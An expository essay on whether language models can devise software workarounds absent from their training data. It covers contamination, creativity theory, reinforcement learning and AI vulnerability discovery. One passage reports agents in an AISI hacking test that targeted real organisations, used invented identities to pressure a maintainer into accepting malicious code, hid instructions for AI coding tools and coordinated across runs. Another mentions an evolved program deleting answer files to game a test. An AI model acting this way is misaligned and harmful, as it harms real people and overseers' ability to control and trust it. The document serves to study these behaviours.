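# Can language models produce workarounds absent from their training data, and how would we tell?

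## What would count as a workaround absent from the training data?

Large language models learn to produce text and computer code from very large collections of existing text and code. The strongest models now find unreported flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Such a program is a workaround, meaning a way to get a result that a system's designers meant to prevent. People disagree about whether a model can produce a workaround that it did not take, in some form, from its training data.

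*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI company Anthropic, argues that a model's discovery of a previously unknown flaw "must be genuine", because the flaw cannot have appeared in the text the model learned from. flyingpenguin's blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* dismisses one of the same model's most publicized discoveries as "just retrieval". In August 2026, James Kettle, director of research at the web-security company PortSwigger, considered a higher standard, original research. Kettle wrote in *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) that everyone accepts that AI can find flaws, "but many claim it can't do original research". Kettle built a system to test that claim and became convinced that it is false. These writers mean different things by "new", so more than one of them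 could be right.

### The terms

Training data means everything a model learned from. It includes the pretraining corpus, which is an enormous mass of text and code, and fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of examples that shape the model afterwards. It also includes the tasks a model practises in reinforcement learning, where the training process strengthens whatever led to success. A riddle could reach a model through any of these sources, as a forum post, a worked example or an exercise. The training cutoff is the date after which published material should be missing, so a model with a cutoff of June 2025 should contain nothing from a report published that August.

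Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, came across a plain case in Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its data. One of the reinforcement-learning sets contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test on which the same developers reported results. (They have since fixed the error.)

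A solution's provenance is whether it came from the training data, a source the model looked up, or the model's own work. A correct solution usually looks the same whether the model remembered it, looked it up or worked it out. Occasionally the output reveals the provenance. When Carlini and colleagues asked a model to exploit flaws that were already public, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs.

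Prior art, a patent-law term for earlier public work that already contains the supposedly new idea, is easy to miss. In *Can AI do novel security research?*, Kettle (2026) recalls that the best ideas in an early machine-generated batch were old, but so obscure that they "might look novel to someone new to the field".

The security terms are easier to keep straight with an everyday system in mind, such as the ticket barriers at a railway station.

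| Term | Meaning | At the ticket barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do | The gate stays open long enough for two people |
| Exploit | A program or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve a forbidden effect | Walking close behind a passenger who has paid |
| Zero-day | A vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers | The railway has no idea that the gate is slow |
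| N-day | A vulnerability already disclosed, usually with a patch (a correction) | The railway has announced the fault and sent out a repair, which some stations have yet to fit |
| CVE | An entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities | The fault's numbered line in a public list of barrier faults |
| Mitigation | A built-in defence that makes vulnerabilities harder to exploit | A buzzer that sounds when two people pass on one ticket |

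Whether a flaw is a zero-day depends only on what the software's maintainers know, so a zero-day can be a kind of flaw that textbooks have covered for decades.

### Three senses of "absent"

Someone who searches all of a model's training data for a workaround has to decide what counts as a match. In the weakest sense of "absent", no document contains the solution in the same words or code. In a stronger sense, no document contains the idea in any wording. In the strongest sense, the idea is also out of reach of routine variation. A competent person who had read all the training data would still not find it by applying a known trick to a similar problem, changing a number, or swapping one part for another.

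The exact text of a workaround can easily be absent from training data that contains the idea, and Spiesberger and colleagues measured part of this gap. They call a training item an exact duplicate of a test question if it contains the question verbatim, apart from formatting, and a semantic duplicate if it shares the question's underlying logic, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. In one of their pairs, both solutions flatten a nested list but use different methods, and a search for matching text would not connect them.

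They looked for such pairs in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and in a 1% sample of its pretraining data, with a language model judging the closest matches. Every exercise in MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The researchers then ran the filters that AI developers use to remove test questions from training data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and the filters combined removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

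People often rewrite basic programming exercises, so those rates would be a poor guess for obscure software flaws. Even within CodeForces, the easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate. But text matching has the same weakness for software flaws, so a search that finds no matching string establishes absence only in the weakest sense.

In another experiment relevant to routine variation, they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the half used for training and the half held back. A manual check of the closest matches in Olmo 3's original training data had found nothing resembling MuSR questions, so the held-back questions were probably absent in substance as well as wording, yet training on similar questions still helped. Accuracy on a related test stayed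 flat, which suggests that the gain was narrow, although Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test.

A human case shows how a finding can pass the weakest test and fail the strongest. In 2021 attackers were exploiting a flaw in the part of Apple's Safari browser that stores data for web pages. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022), a survey for Project Zero, Google's team of zero-day hunters, describes the flaw as "very, very similar" to a bug that the developers of Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, had fixed in January 2020. If a model with a training cutoff in late 2020 had found the Safari flaw first, no document in its training data would have described that flaw, so the text would have been absent. But the Chromium fix was public, and researchers routinely check whether one browser shares another's bug, a practice they call variant analysis.

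"Routine" has no precise boundary. Patent examiners ask whether an invention would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field, and they need a skilled person to answer. Judging whether a model's workaround is routine probably requires a skilled person too.

### Four levels of novelty

We can divide novelty into four levels, using the station example again. Suppose railway staff everywhere already know about two faults. Some gates close too slowly, and some reopen when their safety sensor detects an obstacle.

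A passenger notices that the gates at Northgate station also close too slowly, which nobody had reported before. This is a new instance of a known kind of flaw.

Another passenger pushes a suitcase in front of the safety sensor to reopen the gate, then walks through while the gate slowly closes. Both faults were on record, but nobody had described using them together, so this is a new combination.

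A new technique is a way of exploiting flaws, or of attacking a cipher, that no earlier work describes. For example, a barrier might use two sensors to distinguish people entering from people leaving, based on which sensor they cover first. Someone might then get in by using an umbrella to cover the sensors in the order of someone leaving. This would be a new technique if nobody had written about getting past a barrier by making it register the wrong direction of travel, even though staff already knew that sensors make mistakes.

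A new class is a kind of vulnerability that nobody had recognised as a kind. Suppose every barrier on the network works perfectly, but an inspector realises that the fare system reconstructs each journey from the records of two stations, and that these records can conflict about whether a journey took place even when both stations follow the rules. This is the first fault on file that arises between barriers rather than in one of them. Once it has a name, people start finding it in car parks and on toll roads.

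Real cases fit the ladder less neatly, partly because a flaw and its exploit can be on different rungs. FORCEDENTRY, one of the attacks in Stone's survey, broke into iPhones. Its first stage exploited a "classic integer overflow", in which a number grows too big for the space the programmer set aside for it. Yet two Project Zero researchers ranked the exploit among the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen.

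New combinations are also easy to produce if the definition is loose. The security researcher Sean Heelan had AI agents write exploits for a previously unknown flaw. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, he calls the resulting chains of steps novel, but adds that this is true "by definition", since any exploit for an unknown flaw has to be. A claim that a model produced a new combination is meaningful only if the way the parts are joined is itself undocumented.

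Kettle offers a practical test, drawn from work on web servers, for telling a technique from an instance. A trick that succeeds against several different servers is probably a research discovery, while one that succeeds against only one may be a one-off bug in that product. New classes are harder to date, because examples can exist for years before anyone sees what they have in common. Kettle searched for prior art on a claimed new class and found an earlier attack on one server, which its discoverer had not generalised. Whether the class counts as new depends on whether its discovery is credited to the earlier example or to the generalisation.

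### Boden on creativity

The four levels compare a workaround with the public record, and the three senses of "absent" compare it with one model's training data. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, makes much the same distinction for people in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. She counts an idea or a made object as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and she distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, however many others had it before. It is H-creative (H for historical) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Boden's example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The child is being imaginative even though Shakespeare had the idea first. The child deserves less credit if an adult steered the conversation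 and supplied one or more of the key ideas, and the same is true of a model whose user supplies the decisive hint.

Whether a workaround was absent from the training data is a question about P-creativity, because it concerns what this particular model had to go on, whereas whether it has prior art is a question about H-creativity. A model that reinvents a technique published after its training cutoff is P-creative but not H-creative. An idea can also seem new when it isn't, hence Boden's qualification "so far as we know". It may appear in no public source and still be common knowledge in some trade, or be part of training material that a developer never released. One exploit from the experiment used an approach that was new to Heelan, who could find no written example of it but suspected that professional exploit developers and regulars at hacking competitions already knew it.

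Boden also distinguishes three ways that new ideas arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within what Boden calls a conceptual space, an established style of thinking with its own rules. Transformational creativity changes those rules, so that people can think things that were previously unthinkable. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a paper on reasoning in language models, describes the last two in terms of problem-solving, with exploration changing the candidate solution under fixed rules and transformation changing the rules that determine which solutions are admissible.

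Exploration can be a significant achievement. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) illustrates it with the famous move 37 by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players. The move obeyed every rule of the game. The paper's examples of transformation are non-Euclidean geometry and Einstein's relativity.

Finding a new instance is therefore exploration, and finding a new combination is combinational creativity. A new technique fits Boden's image of "building a new road", which changes the map less than re-routing the motorway does. A new class comes closest to re-routing the motorway. The match is loose, and the two orders differ. Boden ties each kind of creativity to a kind of surprise and finds the surprise of exploration more interesting than that of combination, whereas the ladder places a new combination above a new instance.

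Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, held that AI can model all three forms of creativity. The hard part, on Boden's account, was getting a program to judge which of its new ideas were worth keeping, because human values are so difficult to state. Exploits largely avoid that difficulty. As Heelan points out, an exploit is supposed to let you do something you should not be able to do, and after running it you either can or can't. An exploit's value is therefore seldom in doubt, and the argument is almost entirely about whether it is new.

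Carlini and colleagues rely on the weakest sense of "absent". They argue that nobody had described the flaw, so the model cannot have recalled a description. The flyingpenguin post relies on the idea being present elsewhere, in an old fix to related code. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports a broader complaint, that language models "lack creativity and mostly reflect content in their pretraining data". People who make this complaint seem to want more than routine variation, perhaps transformation in Boden's sense. Kettle argues from history and counts a technique as new if no one had published it, regardless of what the model had read.

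### How often people meet the standard

CSET also observes that most of the security flaws people discover in a year are variants or instances of known patterns, and that people rarely discover an entirely new class. CSET gives no counts, but Project Zero's yearly reviews of zero-days used in real attacks include some.

Of the 58 such zero-days that came to light in 2021, Stone judged only two to be novel, both part of FORCEDENTRY. One was novel for the sophistication of its exploit, and the other for escaping a sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits what a program can touch) using only logic errors. Stone doesn't credit either with opening a new class. Thirty-nine of the 58 were memory-corruption flaws, which Stone calls the standard way of attacking software for the last few decades. Other years look similar on a narrower measure, which counts only zero-days closely related to a particular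 earlier flaw. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, put a quarter of the 2020 cases in this group, and Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* counts 17 of the 41 from 2022.

These counts cover only attacks that somebody caught and disclosed, and unfamiliar techniques may well be harder to catch. They also reflect what attackers needed more than what they could do. Stone's explanation for 2021 was that the old methods still worked, so attackers had no reason to develop new ones. Academic and industrial researchers, who win reputations for new ideas, would presumably produce more new techniques. Still, Heelan says that exploit developers in general usually rely on well-known gaps in a mitigation rather than finding a new way to break it for each exploit.

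So most human experts would fail if their work had to introduce a new class, or at least a new technique, to count as original, as some demand of models. Some people do meet that standard, such as Kettle, who has presented new research at Black Hat, one of the main security conferences, ten years running. It is reasonable to ask whether a model can do the same, but the standard is far too strict as a test of whether a model does more than retrieve, because it would also classify most professional bug-hunters as retrieval systems.

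## How could a model reach a solution its training data lacks?

A model can arrive at a workaround in four ways. It can recall one from its training, apply a learned procedure to a new case, join parts that it learned separately, or search by trying things and keeping what works. Only recall requires the workaround itself to be in the training data, because the other three can build it from simpler things the model has learned. A model often combines these methods, for instance by recalling a standard piece of code, adapting it to an unfamiliar program and then testing variants until one runs.

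### Recall and learned procedures

A model must have seen the date somewhere to say what year the Beinecke Library opened. But it needs only the method to find the slope of the line through two points, even if those points appear in no document. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for this difference by estimating which training documents had made each answer more likely.

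The direct way to measure a document's influence is to delete it, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Nobody can afford that for millions of documents, so the researchers used a mathematical estimate called an influence function:

influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. L is the model's error in predicting document x, and its gradient ∇L determines the direction in which training on x moves the parameters. f measures how probable the answer is under the model, and ∇f gives the parameter changes that would affect it most. H, a matrix of second derivatives, corrects for how sharply the training error curves in each direction. A document scores high if training on it makes the answer more probable.

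The team applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, it appeared for 7.4% of the smaller model's and none of the larger model's.

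Documents that gave the method, in code or in equations, ranked high for the slope questions. At least one such document was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, as one would expect if the models used the method rather than stored answers.

Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that had not ranked among the most influential. This suggests that the model was applying a procedure rather than recalling answers that were missing from the sample, but it doesn't prove it. Most of the training data lay outside the sample, and a few rare documents there might have influenced the model more than anything inside it. The researchers think this is unlikely for sums as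 simple as theirs, but it would be harder to dismiss for an obscure exploit described on three web pages. They also left out the fine-tuning data.

Solving a slope problem with new numbers is a very mild form of novelty, comparable in security to finding a new flaw of a known kind. If models look for flaws the way they calculate slopes, they could learn to find such flaws from documents about old ones, but Ruis and colleagues traced no security questions. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) adds a little support of a different kind. In its experiments, models trained on abstract, structured data before any ordinary text later learned better from language, code and mathematics. This suggests that a model can learn some procedures separately from any subject matter.

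### Joining known parts

A model that knows two techniques may still be unable to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, isolated this step with an artificial task. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16 for one that collapses runs of the same letter. They taught a small open model what each function does, then hid the definitions and trained the model with reinforcement learning, with feedback only on whether its final answer was correct. They tested it on functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning.

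When the model practised only single functions, it got about 90% of those right but almost none of the problems that nested three functions. When it practised nested pairs, its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although it had practised neither. Training it to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs barely helped. To improve substantially on the longer problems in this experiment, the model had to practise combining functions and find out whether it had succeeded.

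Models have had less success in other experiments. In *OMEGA* (2025), models learned pairs of mathematical skills separately, often reaching more than 69% accuracy on each, but usually failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five sub-problems only if its earlier training had included some two-part chains. Without them, the model made no progress, even though it could solve each sub-problem separately.

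The paper notes that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues. Task difficulty may explain the difference. The model Yuan and colleagues trained practised on pairs, some of which it could already solve, while a model that starts on longer chains may never succeed and so have no successes to learn from.

A model can also succeed at combining parts in some arrangements but not others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models reused smaller calculations to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and with new arrangements of steps. They learned calculations that split into two balanced halves earlier than long, lopsided ones, some of which remained difficult.

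### Search and the number of attempts

A model can also reach a solution that it would hardly ever produce on request, if it gets enough attempts and can recognise success. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

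1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model takes a route once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance that 1,000 attempts all miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so a search of that size finds the route about 63% of the time.

| Attempts | Route taken 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

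The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that always solves one problem in 1,000 and never solves the rest also has an average success rate of 1 in 1,000, but repeated attempts won't solve any more problems.

A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails on every attempt in a test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that after 128 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 128 attempts would probably include at least one success.

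Blind repetition is also an inefficient way to search. To show how quickly chains of steps become unreachable, Wang and colleagues use the example of a five-step route where the model gets each step right 30% of the time. It would complete the whole route with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024, which is roughly once in 400 attempts. If the model can check each step before going on, it needs an average of about 3.3 tries per step, or 17 in all. Software often provides this kind of feedback by crashing or printing an error, and the next attempt can start from there.

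A model cannot reach some solutions without feedback, however many attempts it gets. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. A model that has to look up both the director and the director's nationality cannot write the second query until it has read the result of the first, so even a thousand attempts of one query each don't help. Zhai and colleagues therefore measure success against both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction in each attempt.

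All of this depends on a reliable automatic check of success. Without one, the search in the example leaves the model with 1,000 candidates and no way to tell which one works. Even a check that wrongly accepts only 1% of failures would pass about ten false successes for every real one in 1,000 attempts, and somebody would have to sort them out by hand. Exploits suit search unusually well because, as Heelan noted, running one shows whether it works.

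### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning makes search part of training. The model attempts each problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass an automatic check. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce solutions that the base model (the version before reinforcement learning) could already reach.

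Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for the sceptical answer in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared how base models of up to 32 billion parameters and versions trained with reinforcement learning performed on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a hard competition exam, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

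The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on a set of school mathematics problems and found a valid argument for 24 of the 25 problems, so lucky guesses do not explain these successes. They also argue that the base model was already likely to produce the trained models' solutions, but they analyzed only two problems to support this.

Yue and colleagues compare a model trained with reinforcement learning to its base model, not a base model to its training data. Even if they are right about all of this, their results don't show that the solutions were in the training data. When a base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, that solution may itself be a new combination, and reinforcement learning could then make the model produce it regularly.

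The sceptical side also has a theoretical argument. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that this kind of training cannot make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answer. Taken strictly, the proof rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every possible string some probability, however tiny. In practice, what training can achieve depends on how small a probability it can still work with.

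Several researchers have replied that comparing models at large k, with many attempts per problem, hides real gains. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the base models could already solve many of the test problems with enough attempts, which left little to learn. On their own nested functions, where the base model almost always failed, reinforcement learning raised success even at large k. In ProRL, a 2025 experiment in prolonged reinforcement learning, the range of solvable problems kept growing on some hard coding tasks and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

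Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total fell. They attribute the losses to training on problems the model could already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem cannot expand the set of problems it can solve but can make its answers more uniform. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model could solve more problems on the difficult tests than the base model could. At 256 attempts, the full method they built on this idea beat the base model by 10 percentage points on one competition exam, but by less than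 half a point or not at all on three other tests.

The common forms of reinforcement learning compare each attempt at a problem with the average of its group, so a model learns nothing from the reward on problems it always fails. (Chen and colleagues avoided this by penalising failures directly.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, supplied a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, followed this with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by half a point. This shows that a model may need only a little outside help. But the teacher's solutions are now part of the training data, and the model gets less credit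 for what it learned from them, as Boden's child does when an adult supplies the key idea.

Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction with an environment might change their result, and Zhai and colleagues tested this on models that could run searches. On questions where one search depends on the result of another, reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve 5 problems out of 100 that it could not solve before, while it lost the ability to solve 1. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion, but it is small. On mathematics problems that the training did not cover, the same model gained 3 and lost 3, which gives some idea of the noise.

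Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) come closest to testing for solutions absent from the training data in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, because they knew exactly what their model had learned from. They pretrained a small model only on elementary steps for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it for correct final answers. The model began to merge several steps into one valid larger step and to reuse these shortcuts on new problems. It solved problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. In a second experiment, they trained an existing language model to simplify logic circuits. After training, it could find compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before.

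Wang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two camps. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate of each step in a five-step chain from 30% to 70%, the success rate of the whole chain rises from 0.24% to about 17%. The model could already do every step, but it now solves a problem that had looked impossible in about one of every six attempts. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, but the change matters to someone defending a computer system either way.

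Studies of models' internals have not settled the argument. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changed what a model wrote but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. These findings concern different parts of the models' internals, so both could be correct.

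Reinforcement learning can also make unusual solutions harder to get. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied this in Countdown, where a computer can list every valid solution. As training went on, their model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of valid solutions it found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. The missing solutions were mostly ones the model no longer started. When the researchers supplied just the first number and first operation of a neglected solution, the model's rate of completing it rose from 1.8% to 21%. If the same holds for exploits, a short hint from a user could lead the model to an unusual approach it would rarely try unprompted, and it would be hard to tell whether the idea came from the user or the model.

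On this evidence, reinforcement learning can teach a model solutions that its base version would practically never reach, if the model has the component skills and sometimes succeeds, or gets help. The gains on realistic tasks have been modest, but the models in these experiments are far smaller than the ones that now find unreported flaws.

### Search without human text

All the language models in this dispute were first trained on human text or, in one case, on examples from a program the researchers wrote. A sceptic can therefore suspect that the training data contained the key idea. Some older systems learned from no text, so that suspicion doesn't apply to them.

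Digital evolution makes random changes to a population of programs or simulated creatures, keeps those that score best, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' stories about it. In one, programs competed at a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. An evolved player won by making moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory representing the board and crashed. In another, an evolving program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the faulty test gave it a perfect score because there was nothing to compare its output with.

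*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes OpenAI agents that learned hide-and-seek by playing against one another in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Their only reward was for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps. After the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, the seekers discovered they could stand on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The researchers had not known their simulation allowed this.

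These agents had no documents to recall, but search and a score were enough to produce workarounds that their designers had not written down or foreseen. The hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of rounds, though, in a small world where each round took very little compute. A language model starts with far more knowledge and often needs far fewer attempts, which makes it more capable and its solutions harder to trace.

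### Unforeseen and new

The noughts-and-crosses trick surprised people, but making a rival's computer run out of memory was already a familiar form of attack. The evolved player found it independently, so in Boden's terms it was new to the player but not historically new. Surprise depends on what observers expect, and these observers may have expected too little.

The same caution applies to a more serious case. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off and internet access allowed. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.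 Most belonged to one sustained line of activity, so they are not 19 separate discoveries. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI writes of "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and calls the conduct "possible, sustained, and new". Its report compares the conduct only with that of earlier AI agents, not with what people have done. AISI staff had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way and had not expected it to go so far.

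People had done something very similar. In March 2024, Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. Whoever planted it had spent more than two years contributing to the project under what appears to be an invented name, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control. The case was widely reported, so the training data of a model released in 2026 very probably included accounts of it. Some of the agent's other attempts involved hiding instructions where AI coding tools might follow them, a method that security researchers have discussed publicly since 2022.

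The hardest action to match to an example in training data is one agent's offer, in public messages, to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. The agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used. People also share accounts and leave each other notes, but separate runs of a test are not supposed to be able to do so.

AISI's explanation for the behaviour resembles the account of search above. The agents kept looking for a way to complete a hard task, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behaviour, because some agents used methods that weren't permitted even when they had the instructions they needed. The precedents also cannot show where the agents' ideas came from. An agent with open internet access could have remembered a known method, looked it up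 during the test or worked it out again.

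## What unreported flaws have models found?

Since 2024, models have found thousands of software flaws that nobody appears to have reported before. In the earliest cases, people gave the model a lot of help with where to look.

### The first finds

In October 2024, an AI agent called Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database program. Google Project Zero (2024), which developed the agent with Google DeepMind, believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

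The team showed Big Sleep, an agent running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a recent change to the SQLite code and asked whether related problems remained. They thought this approach, called variant analysis, suited models better than an open-ended search. The change turned out to be only loosely related to the flaw Big Sleep found. The agent could run SQLite in a debugger to test its guesses. Its first test failed because the team's copy of SQLite lacked a component, so it switched to another component and crashed the program through a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for. It explained the cause clearly only after the crash. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before it reached an official release.

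Project Zero then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The fuzzer had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built for a particular program would probably be at least as good as Big Sleep at finding flaws.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems analyzed 54 million lines of real code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and 18 real ones. The code's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18.

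DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total cost of the final at $359,000, or about $152 per successful submission. Language models accounted for $82,000 of this, and other computing for the rest. The systems combined models with older techniques, so the 18 real flaws they found cannot be credited to the models alone.

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a much simpler search, which Sean Heelan ran in 2025 with OpenAI's o3 model and no tools. Heelan had already found a flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and wanted to see whether o3 could find it too. It was a use-after-free flaw, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, told it to look for flaws of that kind, and repeated the request 100 times.

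o3 found the known flaw once. While reading the other reports, Heelan noticed one that described a similar flaw in the code for logging off, and this one was a zero-day. Only about one report in 50 was useful, so the method needed an expert who was willing to read a lot of wrong answers. Heelan had also supplied both the kind of flaw and the place to look. But the expert learned something from the model, because o3's report made Heelan realise that the fix Heelan had proposed for the first flaw was inadequate.

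By late 2025, it was no longer rare for models to find unreported flaws. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports more than 70 flaws on Big Sleep's public list and 10 CVEs for OpenAI's Aardvark agent. Irregular, which tests the security risks of AI models, had also found three zero-days by accident when a system it had built to evaluate models turned up real bugs.

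### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, needed much less direction. Carlini and colleagues tested it on zero-days because it had mastered most of their existing tests and because they wanted to rule out recall of a published flaw.

The researchers put each program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. They asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It repeated this until it either concluded there was no flaw or produced a bug report with a working demonstration. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers told each copy of the model to focus on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most promising. Another copy then screened out reports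 of trivial bugs.

People chose the programs and designed this process, but in almost every case nobody intervened after the first request. Stronger models seem to benefit less from detailed preparation. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) compared a bare request to look for vulnerabilities with a detailed prompt that included a map of the code's structure. The detailed prompt increased the number of flaws a small model found, weighted by severity, by 86%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the increase was 2%, which was within the normal variation between runs.

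Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws, partly because these are easy to verify. A tool called AddressSanitizer watches a program as it runs and stops it with an error if it uses memory it shouldn't. The model can use this check to discard its own mistakes before anyone reads them. The researchers had earlier sent 112 bugs found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, and all of them were real.

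A crash shows that a flaw exists, but someone still has to judge how serious it is. Anthropic hired security professionals to review 198 of the reports. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model on 89% of them and were within one level on 98%.

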